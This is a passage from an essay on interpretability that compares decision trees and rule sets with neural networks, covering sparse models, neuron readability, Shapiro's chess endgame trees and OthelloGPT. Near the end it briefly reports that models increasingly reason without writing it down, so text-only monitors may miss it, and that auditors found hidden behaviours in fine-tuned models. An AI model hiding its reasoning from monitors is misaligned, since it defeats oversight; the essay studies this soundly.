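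This is the main objection to building readability in. Companies don't train their strongest models this way, and they won't while it takes so much compute. Gao and colleagues agree that their method will probably never produce a frontier model. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the first author, calls the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach" that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. It is also unclear how much the method could explain even with unlimited compute. In a comment on Gao's 2025 forum post about the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that the circuitry for a model's goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

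One reply is to use small, readable models as references. If sparse and dense networks learn similar mechanisms, a circuit found in a sparse model suggests what to look for in a dense one, as happened with the shared bracket mistake. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million parameters that were trained at several levels of sparsity, partly because sparser circuits are easier to extract and compare.

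Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary. They suggest training such a pair only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as cases of deception, which would need less compute.

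The other reply is to constrain only part of the model. Rudin's group built an image network this way that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and she reports that it is about as accurate as the network it was based on. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of similar designs for language, suggests that a model can be both large and transparent.

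The largest test of this idea here is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company inserted a layer of concepts just before the output. The layer has over 33,000 labelled concepts and three times as many unlabelled ones, which the model learns for itself. The score for each possible token $y$ is then an exact sum,

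$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever bypasses the concepts. The extra layer accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters. Steerling came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In smaller test models, the cost of the constraint did not grow with scale.

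That is far less demanding than weight sparsity, but it makes much less of the model readable. Concepts, including unlabelled ones, account for about 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. The sum is exact only for the last step. An ordinary dense transformer still computes how strongly each concept is present, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the entire model is understandable. The labels can also mislead. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so the sum would give the concept's contribution correctly but the label would leave out part of what it encodes.

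## The view that neural networks are a different case

Misleading labels like "sports" are unlikely in a decision tree, because people name the tree's tests before the program learns anything. Some researchers think neural networks should be studied more like organisms than like software. If they are right, the trouble people had with trees may be poor evidence about networks.

The view goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues set out the research programme on circuits. They were studying an image classifier called InceptionV1, and they compared their work to early microscopy. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits that people can study, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

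*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, defends this view on philosophical grounds. Programmers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but during training its components take on roles that nobody planned. Kästner and Crook therefore argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism. Biologists break a behaviour down into sub-functions, assign each one to a part, interfere with the parts to test the assignment, and then try to reconstruct the system from what they have learned. They repeat this process many times, as a community. Kästner and Crook accept that this may take much more time and labour than developing a method that explains one kind of output.

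In Shapiro's structured induction, the experts know what each part is for because they chose the parts, whereas a biologist has to find out by taking apart something that already works.

A difference between trees and networks supports this view only if it removes whatever went wrong with trees or makes the comparison irrelevant. The warning is an inference from an easy case to a hard one, so a difference that only makes networks harder to read strengthens the warning.

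### Named tests and discovered features

The umbrella decision tree tests whether someone is sheltered, and "sheltered" means the same thing to the people who supplied the examples and the people who read the tree. Researchers studying a neural network start out knowing neither which part to look at nor what it means. Williams and colleagues recommend separating these two questions, as philosophers do, by calling the internal signal the vehicle and what it stands for the content, and researchers can be wrong about either.

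If the superposition hypothesis is right, the vehicles are hard to find because they are directions spread across many neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and cited a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model in the same work, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

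Researchers therefore looked for something other than neurons. Anthropic (2025) described an approach that first identifies features and then works out the circuits that connect them. In the first step, the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how researchers set it up. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for someone who assumes that a network has one true set of parts. They would judge a set of parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

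Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since turned against much of this work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main examples. In the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the team assumed that later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination of neurons. The circuit was the only one of its kind that the team published or that Cammarata ever saw. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

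Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had a neuron for each kind. If networks saved space by packing unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. These experiments are better evidence than the rereading of old examples, though they cover only one family of image classifiers and depend on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

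The retraining result also counts against the claim that readability must be built in through a special constraint, because engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, and readability came as a side effect. It does confirm that design affects how readable a network is. An earlier design, SoLU, was meant to make neurons easier to interpret. It raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35 to 60 per cent, but according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, it may have made other features even harder to find.

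### Single neurons in language models

Most neurons in a transformer are in its MLP blocks, which alternate with the attention heads. Each one adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream $x$, multiplied by its activation $a_i$:

$$x \leftarrow x + a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$$

The activation changes with the text, but the vector is fixed after training. A negative activation pushes in the opposite direction, so Cammarata counts two "poles" for each neuron. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

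These numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata explains such responses as offshoots of an original meaning. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but an auditor who can call an odd response an offshoot will find fewer unrelated jobs. Cammarata advises against relying on the exact figure.

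In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the name John on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so a researcher who relied on that description would have missed this shared effect.

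Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens estimates which words a pattern at an intermediate layer makes the model more likely to produce later. It averages the effects of small changes at that layer on what comes after, over many positions in text. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

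The 1 per cent figure concerns what a neuron adds at a given moment. A neuron can pass that test while firing on unrelated texts, so the figure does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons respond to only one kind of input. The lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and propose a version that mostly discards those positions.

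Goodfire's own measurements came out in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They then grouped each neuron's important firings by which neurons drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were "genuinely polysemantic".

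Other work supports this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through them. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both camps could be partly right. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference.

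Potts, who had defended interpretability against its critics, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Both commented before the November measurements, which partly answer the objection that the essay was a hunch. The share of readable parts also depends heavily on which kind of part is examined and how readability is tested. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, could reliably describe fewer than 2 per cent of the individual weights in ordinary dense models.

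If Cammarata is broadly right about neurons, networks are more like decision trees than most researchers had thought, since they too consist largely of parts that a person can name. This makes the field's task easier, but it undermines the view that networks are a different case, because the warning was about models that people failed to understand even though they could read the parts. If Cammarata is wrong, and researchers have to untangle features before they can read them, networks are less like trees but harder to read, which also supports the warning.

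### A product for users, a hypothesis for researchers

A learned tree was a finished product, often for someone with other work to do, such as a doctor or a plant operator, whereas a circuit is a claim about a network that researchers can keep correcting. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability with the theorists, who test hypotheses and refine them over time. The specialists who studied networks trained on group operations refined their explanations in this way, going through three accounts of those networks.

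The warning from decision trees and rule sets is weaker where its evidence comes from people who read a model once and without help, because a busy user's mistakes are a poor guide to what a research community can work out over several years. This supports the view that neural networks are a different case.

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis about a neural network, and it may describe something the network doesn't do. A decision tree doesn't carry this risk because the tree is itself the model. The risk underlies Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes afterwards, and it strengthens the case for building models that are readable from the start.

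The two audiences also merge when people outside the laboratory read an explanation. Kästner and Crook cite a draft of the EU's AI Act under which the human overseer of a high-risk system should "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic sees a growing need to communicate publicly about why its models misbehave. An overseer or a member of the public who reads such an explanation is in much the same position as the user of an expert system.

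### Intervening on parts and checking every case

Researchers can record every activation in a network, switch off any neuron and run the same input again, which no biologist can do with a brain. Tigges and colleagues used this access to test the names of neurons. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it, and other tests then relied on the description alone:

- A judge model told text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy comparison, since most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's topic.
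- The researchers switched the neuron off and put in activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because a description that merely summarised known examples would be unlikely to beat all of them.

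Nobody needs such experiments with a small tree, because anyone can cross out the shelter test in the umbrella tree and see what changes. Interventions partly make up for the fact that networks cannot be inspected this easily. They test whether a description is accurate, which reduces the worry about false explanations. But they do not test whether people understand an accurate description, so a neuron's name could pass all three tests and still leave a person unable to predict what the network will do.

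A person can also check a small tree on every possible case. The umbrella tree has 12 possible cases, and Shapiro could check a chess endgame exhaustively by computer. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Being able to check every case is a reason to use a small readable model where one is good enough.

Kästner and Crook argue instead that people need to know how a network's parts work together to anticipate what happens in untested cases, since exhaustive testing is often infeasible. Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this mistake. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and knowing about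 these neurons made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

CLIP is a good example of how understanding part of a network can reveal some of what a test would. But it is only one example, and finding these neurons gave no indication of how many other surprises CLIP contained. The ability to intervene is a real difference between neural networks and trees, though it only partly offsets the networks' disadvantage.

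### Whether features recur across networks

Biologists can learn about mouse hearts in general from a few mice, because mice share an anatomy. Kästner and Crook's comparison would be more useful if networks had something like a shared anatomy too. The third claim in *Zoom In*, usually called universality, is that they do. Olah and colleagues' best-known example was the curve detector, which they found in several image classifiers with different architectures.

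Trees give little reason for this kind of hope. Two attributes tied in the wet branch of the umbrella tree, so ID3 could just as well have first tested whether the person was soaked. That would have produced a different tree with the same answers. On noisy data, many different trees can be about equally accurate, which is known as the Rashomon effect, and someone who has learned to read one may have to start again with the next.

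If features do recur across networks, researchers can reuse the names they establish and apply one careful analysis to many networks. That would weaken the warning, since part of the difficulty with networks is the work of explaining each one. It would also make small readable models more useful as references for large ones, which strengthens the case for designing models to be readable.

The evidence for universality is scattered. Cammarata's image models of different sizes seem to have learned related concepts but divided them more or less finely, so a name from one model would apply only roughly to another. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned language models with the originals and found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions. This matters in practice because developers often fine-tune a model before release,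 but it is a weak test of universality, since the fine-tuned model starts with the original's weights. The bracket mistake that Gao and colleagues found in both sparse and dense models is better evidence, though it concerns a single simple task.

Cammarata also reports similar shares of readable neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. This is evidence that neurons are readable in many networks, but it doesn't show that the same features recur, because two readable networks could have little in common. Repeated training can produce different features even from the same starting material, which makes a permanent catalogue of features harder to compile.

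### Scale

Larger networks may have more specific neurons, as Cammarata's image models did, and a neuron for one kind of car is easier to name than a neuron for a vague mixture. But larger networks also have many more neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. It covered 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters.

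In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one name per second, reading the names of the neurons needed for a single token would take about four hours in the smallest model and more than three days in the largest. The number needed rose sixfold in Qwen3 and much less in two other families.

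The same study gives reasons for caution about Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent. Tigges and colleagues left one expert switched on throughout. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, although a better way of choosing neurons lowers this to 12 per cent. In two other models of this type, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens by kind. The study did not check whether this happens in the model Goodfire used.

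AI agents can now do some of the labour by writing the descriptions. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that in 2025 researchers at Anthropic still needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Even when the naming is automated, somebody has to understand the result, unless the reader is to be an AI system. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, since someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

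The large difference in scale therefore strengthens the warning, which doesn't help those who stress how neural networks differ from trees and rule sets. Scale also weakens the case for building readability in, at least as a policy for the strongest models, because Gao and colleagues' method needs extra compute.

### From accepted advice to hidden faults

The explanations in an expert system were meant to get its advice accepted, and a plausible explanation nearly achieved that. Lindsey describes a different aim at Anthropic, where the interpretability team has shifted over the past year from mainly seeking a full understanding of network mechanisms towards catching misaligned behaviour and finding its causes.

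One reason for this view is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Gurnee and colleagues measured and altered internal representations and found reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. A decision tree doesn't have this problem because it produces no separate account of its reasoning that could leave something out.

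Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for the same purpose. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, but most of those Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide it instead.

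An auditor can find faults in a network with a very incomplete explanation of it. If an auditor finds a hidden behaviour by examining a neuron, they can trigger that behaviour to confirm it, even if they don't understand most of the network. The warning therefore matters little here, and the difference from trees is helpful.

By contrast, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it covered the parts of the network and the situations that matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations and even in models not yet built. A description that works well on ordinary text may not hold in those cases. The warning against using interpretations to rule out faults is therefore at least as strong for neural networks as it was for trees.

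The change of aim is also only partial. Rudin's team used readable models to find mistakes in New York's electrical data, and the operators at Hoogovens needed to recognise when their control programs were going wrong. Whether readability has to be built in remains open under either aim, because both constrained and ordinary models can have faults that someone needs to find.

The table sets the six differences against the three lessons.

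| Difference | Readable parts are not enough | Readability must be built in | Networks are a different case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People name a tree's tests but must discover a network's features | Strengthens, since the names are guesses | Weakens, if neurons in ordinary networks are readable | Weakens, if readable neurons make networks more like trees |
| A tree is a product for users, a circuit a hypothesis for researchers | Weakens for readers' mistakes; strengthens for false explanations | Strengthens | Strengthens, until outsiders have to rely on the explanation |
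| Researchers can intervene on a network but cannot check every case | Weakens for false explanations; leaves readers' mistakes alone | Strengthens where a small model is good enough | Strengthens slightly |
| Similar features may recur across networks | Weakens, if they do | Strengthens, if they do | Strengthens, if they do |
| Networks are vastly larger | Strengthens | Weakens, because of the cost | Leaves alone, since this only makes networks harder |
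| The aim is now often to find hidden faults | Weakens for finding faults; strengthens for ruling them out | Leaves alone | Strengthens for finding faults |

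## Do readable parts add up to an understanding of the whole?

Knowing what each neuron in a network responds to is not enough to predict what the network will do, and the same can be true of the tests in a decision tree. Research on circuits depends on solving this problem because, as Barez and colleagues put it, it treats a network as a composition of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. The problem is easier to study in decision trees, because a person can sometimes check a tree on every possible case.

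The best-known report of failure comes from Donald Michie. ID3 had learned a tree for a chess endgame from the complete set of positions. The tree was always right and quick to run, but chess experts could not understand any of it, which Michie described as "just a total blackout". *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* (Gaines, 1995) takes the remark from Quinlan, who was quoting Michie, and the quotation leaves out who the experts were and how they tried to use the tree. Quinlan, who had written ID3 and had good reason to defend it, still agreed that such a tree does not count as knowledge.

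### Shapiro's chess experiment

Shapiro wanted a readable result from the same program. He chose an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move there are 209,718 legal positions, and White can win 129,825 of them. The task is to decide whether a given position is a win for White. None of the chess books he consulted covered this endgame.

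His method, structured induction, works like this:

1. An expert names the considerations that settle the question, such as whether White can safely capture the rook.
2. If a programmer can write a short routine that computes a consideration, it becomes an attribute. Otherwise it becomes a sub-problem, and the expert splits it again.
3. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies example positions for each sub-problem, and ID3 learns a small tree from them. The expert inspects the tree and adds examples until satisfied.
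4. Each finished tree then serves as a single named test in the tree above it.

This produced nine trees on four levels, with at most seven tests in each. They use 36 attributes, which reduce the 209,718 positions to 3,196 distinct patterns. The first version took about four person-weeks and got 1,918 positions wrong. Three more rounds of examples, with help from the chess master Danny Kopec, reduced the errors to 15. Shapiro then obtained a database with the right answer for every position and corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours. He used a running commentary in which the program printed each test and its answer as it worked through a position. Similarly subtle errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long to fix.

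For comparison, he gave ID3 all 36 attributes at once, without the sub-problems. It produced 50 different trees, all correct on every position. They averaged 95.6 nodes, fewer than the 108 in the nine structured trees together, so total size can't explain why the structured version was easier to read.

In the smallest of these unstructured trees, nine tests appear twice, and ideas that the experts had kept together are scattered. For example, the structured version has a single tree for the threat of checkmate, which tests whether the black rook can safely reach a square from which it gives mate and whether the promoted pawn would guard that square. In the unstructured tree, these two tests appear together in two separate branches, mixed with tests for other things. Someone who wanted to know how the program handles mate threats would have to find both places and work out how they differ.

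Shapiro also measured how much the structure helped the learning program, ID3. It could rebuild all nine trees from 61 examples when given the sub-problems, but needed about 175 without them. He then trained 66 unstructured trees on the same 61 examples. On average they were right in 72.1 per cent of positions, not far above the 62 per cent achieved by always answering "won".

He turned this into an estimate in bits. Before any tree is applied, the uncertainty about a random position is

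$$-0.619 \log_2 0.619 - 0.381 \log_2 0.381 \approx 0.959$$

The nine structured trees removed all of the uncertainty, while the 66 unstructured trees removed 0.151 bits on average. Shapiro credited the difference of 0.808 bits, or 84 per cent of the total, to the way the experts had divided the problem. He admitted that ID3's task is also easier when it handles only a few attributes at a time, so part of the difference may be due to the algorithm. The estimate also concerns what a program needs to learn the answer, not what a person needs to understand it. But it does suggest that good examples may be of little use to someone who doesn't know which question each one belongs to.

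### A test that decides nothing

One of the nine trees, which Shapiro called "wkchk", covers positions where White's king may be in check. If it is, White has to use a move to get out of check, and the tree tests whether Black can use that delay to stop the pawn. The numbers show how many positions each answer settles.

```
Is the white king in check?
  no   ->  no useful delay                               150,292
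  yes  ->  Can White safely capture the rook?
    yes  ->  no useful delay                                   0
    no   ->  Does the rook attack the pawn along its rank?
      yes  ->  useful delay                                3,348
      no   ->  Can Black soon attack the promotion square?
        yes  ->  useful delay                             27,677
        no   ->  Can the black king attack b7?
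          yes  ->  useful delay                            1,057
          no   ->  Is there a skewer threat?
            yes  ->  useful delay                             64
            no   ->  Can Black check again to advantage?
              yes  ->  useful delay                          552
              no   ->  no useful delay                     1,364
```

(A skewer is an attack on a piece that has to move out of the way, which exposes another piece behind it. The question about the promotion square is itself a tree of five tests.)

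The question about capturing the rook, which Shapiro labelled "rimmx", settles none of the 184,354 positions that reach this tree. The top-level tree begins with the same question and classifies the 21,391 positions where the answer is yes as won, so they never reach wkchk. The question still looks like the second most important one here, and it makes sense as chess, since a check from a rook that White can take is not much of a threat. It is there because ID3 learned this tree in isolation, from examples in which the rook's safety did matter.

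A reader of this tree could understand all seven questions and apply them correctly, and still be wrong about what the program's answers depend on. The reader would find the error only by looking two trees further up. An experiment on a single part could mislead in the same way. Someone who deleted this test would see no change in any answer and might conclude that the program doesn't use whether White can capture the rook, although it checks that first.

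The top-level tree has the opposite fault, a missing test. The experts had supplied an attribute for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other tests already gave the right answer when White was checkmated. In one such position, that test was wkchk, so the program's commentary would describe Black as gaining time from a check when the game was over. Shapiro thought this mattered because an explanation is of little use if the program gets the right answer for the wrong reason. He proposed letting experts impose conditions such as "the checkmate test must appear in the rule".

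### When two plans interact

Shapiro had tried the method earlier on a simpler endgame, a king and pawn against a lone king. Each sub-problem there is whether White can win in a particular way, such as by running the pawn straight to promotion or getting the king into a standard winning formation. The answers are enough to settle every position with White to move, but not every position with Black to move.

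In the position that exposed the problem, Black can stop the pawn's run by moving the king to g6, g7 or g8, and can prevent the winning formation by moving it to h6. Each tree correctly classifies the plan it covers as one Black can stop, but White wins because no single move stops both.

The logic is easy to state. Let $A(m)$ mean that the pawn's run still works after Black's move $m$, and let $B(m)$ mean the same for the formation. One tree tests whether $A(m)$ holds for every move, and another tests whether $B(m)$ does. But White wins whenever

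$$\text{for every } m:\quad A(m) \text{ or } B(m)$$

and this can be true when neither tree gives a yes. Shapiro had to add an attribute called "interfere" to recognise such positions.

This is a more serious problem than the idle test in wkchk, because both trees here are correct and neither contains anything unnecessary. Studying either tree alone would not have revealed what was missing, because it was a fact about the pair. Shapiro could be sure he had found every such case only because he compared the finished trees with a database of all 83,622 positions.

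Researchers who test a network one part at a time can miss the same kind of fact. If each of two circuits can produce a behaviour on its own, the behaviour persists when researchers remove just one of them and disappears only when they remove both.

### Whether anyone understood the nine trees

Shapiro called the improved readability of his rules the most important result of the thesis. In the section making this claim, he argued that readable rules and a running commentary would let an expert system explain how it reached a conclusion and why it was asking a question, but he reported no test on readers. Elsewhere in the chapter, he graded the products of different methods as "poor", "good" or "excellent" for a human reader, without describing how he chose the grades.

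Shapiro also adopted the limit of seven tests per tree as a design rule before he built the trees. In the discussion, he then presents it as an experimental finding that the human brain can handle trees of up to about seven tests. No tree in the endgame had more than seven tests, so the experiment couldn't have shown what happens with larger trees.

There is some evidence that the people who built the trees understood them. Kopec was able to inspect and improve them. Shapiro began with no knowledge of the endgame and found by the end that he could discuss it with Kopec as an equal. The quick repair of the last 15 errors is also hard to explain if nobody knew how the trees fitted together. But these people had spent weeks on the problem, and some of their understanding may have come from that work rather than from reading the trees. Robert Reinke, a graduate student who extended the work to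 related endgames, wrote in a report that Shapiro reprinted that he and his colleague could often tell what a tree should look like before ID3 had learned it. Reinke also worried that finding a good way to divide larger problems might take an unacceptable amount of work.

The thesis also shows that someone who knows the trees very well can still misstate one. In an appendix, Shapiro translated the nine trees into an English manual for teaching the endgame. The tree that decides whether Black can soon attack the promotion square requires that the black king not be in the rook's way and that *at least one* of four further conditions hold. The manual joins all the conditions with "and", so the black king would have to be on both the a-file and the eighth rank, which is possible only on a8.

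Because of the slip, the manual's rule would answer no in 26,679 of the 27,677 positions where the tree answers yes, since at least one of the four conditions is false in each. The manual's top-level rule also leaves out stalemate, which settles 48 positions in the tree, but keeps the idle test for capturing the rook.

These are probably transcription mistakes, and Shapiro would surely have noticed the "and" if he had tried the written rule on a few positions. Each phrase in the faulty rule describes its attribute well enough, but the word that joins them is wrong, so a proofreader who checked the phrases one by one would have missed the error.

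### The same knowledge in another notation

Gaines went back to Shapiro's data twelve years later and disagreed with him about how readable the trees were. He found the nine trees fairly difficult to understand even separately, and incomprehensible when he merged them into a single diagram. Cendrowska (1987) had already objected that ID3's tree form itself could make its results incomprehensible to people and complicate explanation. If that is right, the difficulty may have come less from chess than from expressing the results as trees.

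Gaines kept the attributes and changed the notation. In his graphs, a default conclusion holds unless exceptions apply, and those exceptions can have their own exceptions. Branches can also rejoin, so a group of tests needed in several places has to be drawn only once. He first tried this on a small chess problem, rook against knight, for which ID3 had learned a sprawling tree. In the new form, 613 of the 647 cases fall under the default that the game is safe, and one sentence describes the other 34. A position is lost only when the rook is in line with the black king and the knight, the rook bears on both, and two further conditions about distances hold.

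For Shapiro's endgame, Gaines's program learned a graph from the 3,196 patterns without being told about the sub-problems. It fits into a single figure. The default is that White wins, which covers 1,616 patterns by itself, and most of the rest fall under a few exceptions. The upper part of the graph looks much like the one he obtained from the experts' nine sub-problems. (The two differ more in the rare cases lower down.)

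Gaines concluded that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes and less in how they had divided the problem, whereas Shapiro had credited the division with 84 per cent of the work. Both can be partly right. Shapiro said that he did not know how he would have found an adequate set of attributes without first working through the sub-problems, so the division had shaped the attributes that Gaines's program started from. Given those attributes, a suitable program could recover much of the structure, but ID3 could not.

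The compact graph has a weakness of its own, which it shares with rule lists. The umbrella problem can be written as a list:

1. IF soaked, THEN do not use the umbrella.
2. IF sheltered, THEN do not use it.
3. IF the weather is wet, THEN use it.
4. Otherwise, do not use it.

The list is correct in all 12 situations, but someone who followed the third rule alone would open an umbrella even indoors. The rule's full condition is "wet, and not soaked, and not sheltered", and the last two parts come from the earlier rules. In a list of 40 rules, the last applies only if the other 39 don't. In a tree, the path to a leaf includes every condition, but the tree often has to repeat the same tests in several branches. Changing the notation therefore shifts some of the reader's work from tracking earlier rules to reading repeated tests.

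Gaines had this problem when he merged the graphs for the sub-problems. To remove the experts' intermediate concepts, such as "a good delay because of a double attack", he had to add conditions to several exceptions to keep those exceptions from applying in the wrong positions. The named concepts had kept double attacks and checks separate, but two of the conditions he added to the part about double attacks came from the part about checks.

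Like Shapiro, Gaines judged readability by eye and had no readers apply his graph to new positions. This was normal, as Freitas observed in *Comprehensible classification models* (2013) that the vast majority of the literature judged such models by predictive accuracy alone. His graph's compactness is easy to verify, though, and it weakens the evidence from Michie's anecdote. If people failed to understand ID3's trees partly because of how they were laid out, that failure doesn't show that readable parts can never add up to an understanding of the whole. A network might likewise become clearer in a notation nobody has tried yet.

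### Rules for the neurons of OthelloGPT

Researchers have recently returned to decision trees as a way to describe neural networks. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that researchers trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Nobody gave the network this rule, but over 99 per cent of its predicted moves are legal. Earlier work found that the network first builds a representation of the board, which researchers can read from its activations, and then uses it to find the legal moves.

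In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the model's neurons with small decision trees. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation from whether each square is empty, "mine" or "theirs", which move was just played and which discs it flipped. The trees are at most four tests deep, and a program rewrites the paths that lead to high activation as rules. One rule might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

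The trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Layers 5 and 6, which work out the legal moves, were the easiest to describe with trees.

The researchers then replaced the well-fitted neurons in whole groups of layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they deleted the same neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply. This is the closest test in this research to Shapiro's check of his assembled trees, because many trees have to work together and errors in one could cause errors in the next. It shows that the trees are good enough to stand in for those neurons. However, the attention heads and all the other neurons were still running as before, so the test doesn't show that the trees together describe the whole network.

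Singh and colleagues ran a finer experiment to test what the rules leave out. For each of the 60 squares on which a player can move, they chose one pattern that makes the move legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. If the rules described the neurons completely, the network should stop predicting the move when only that pattern makes it legal, and its predictions should stay the same when a different pattern does.

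| Effect of switching off the matching neurons | Move legal by the matching pattern | Move legal by another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, for the 48 squares outside the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

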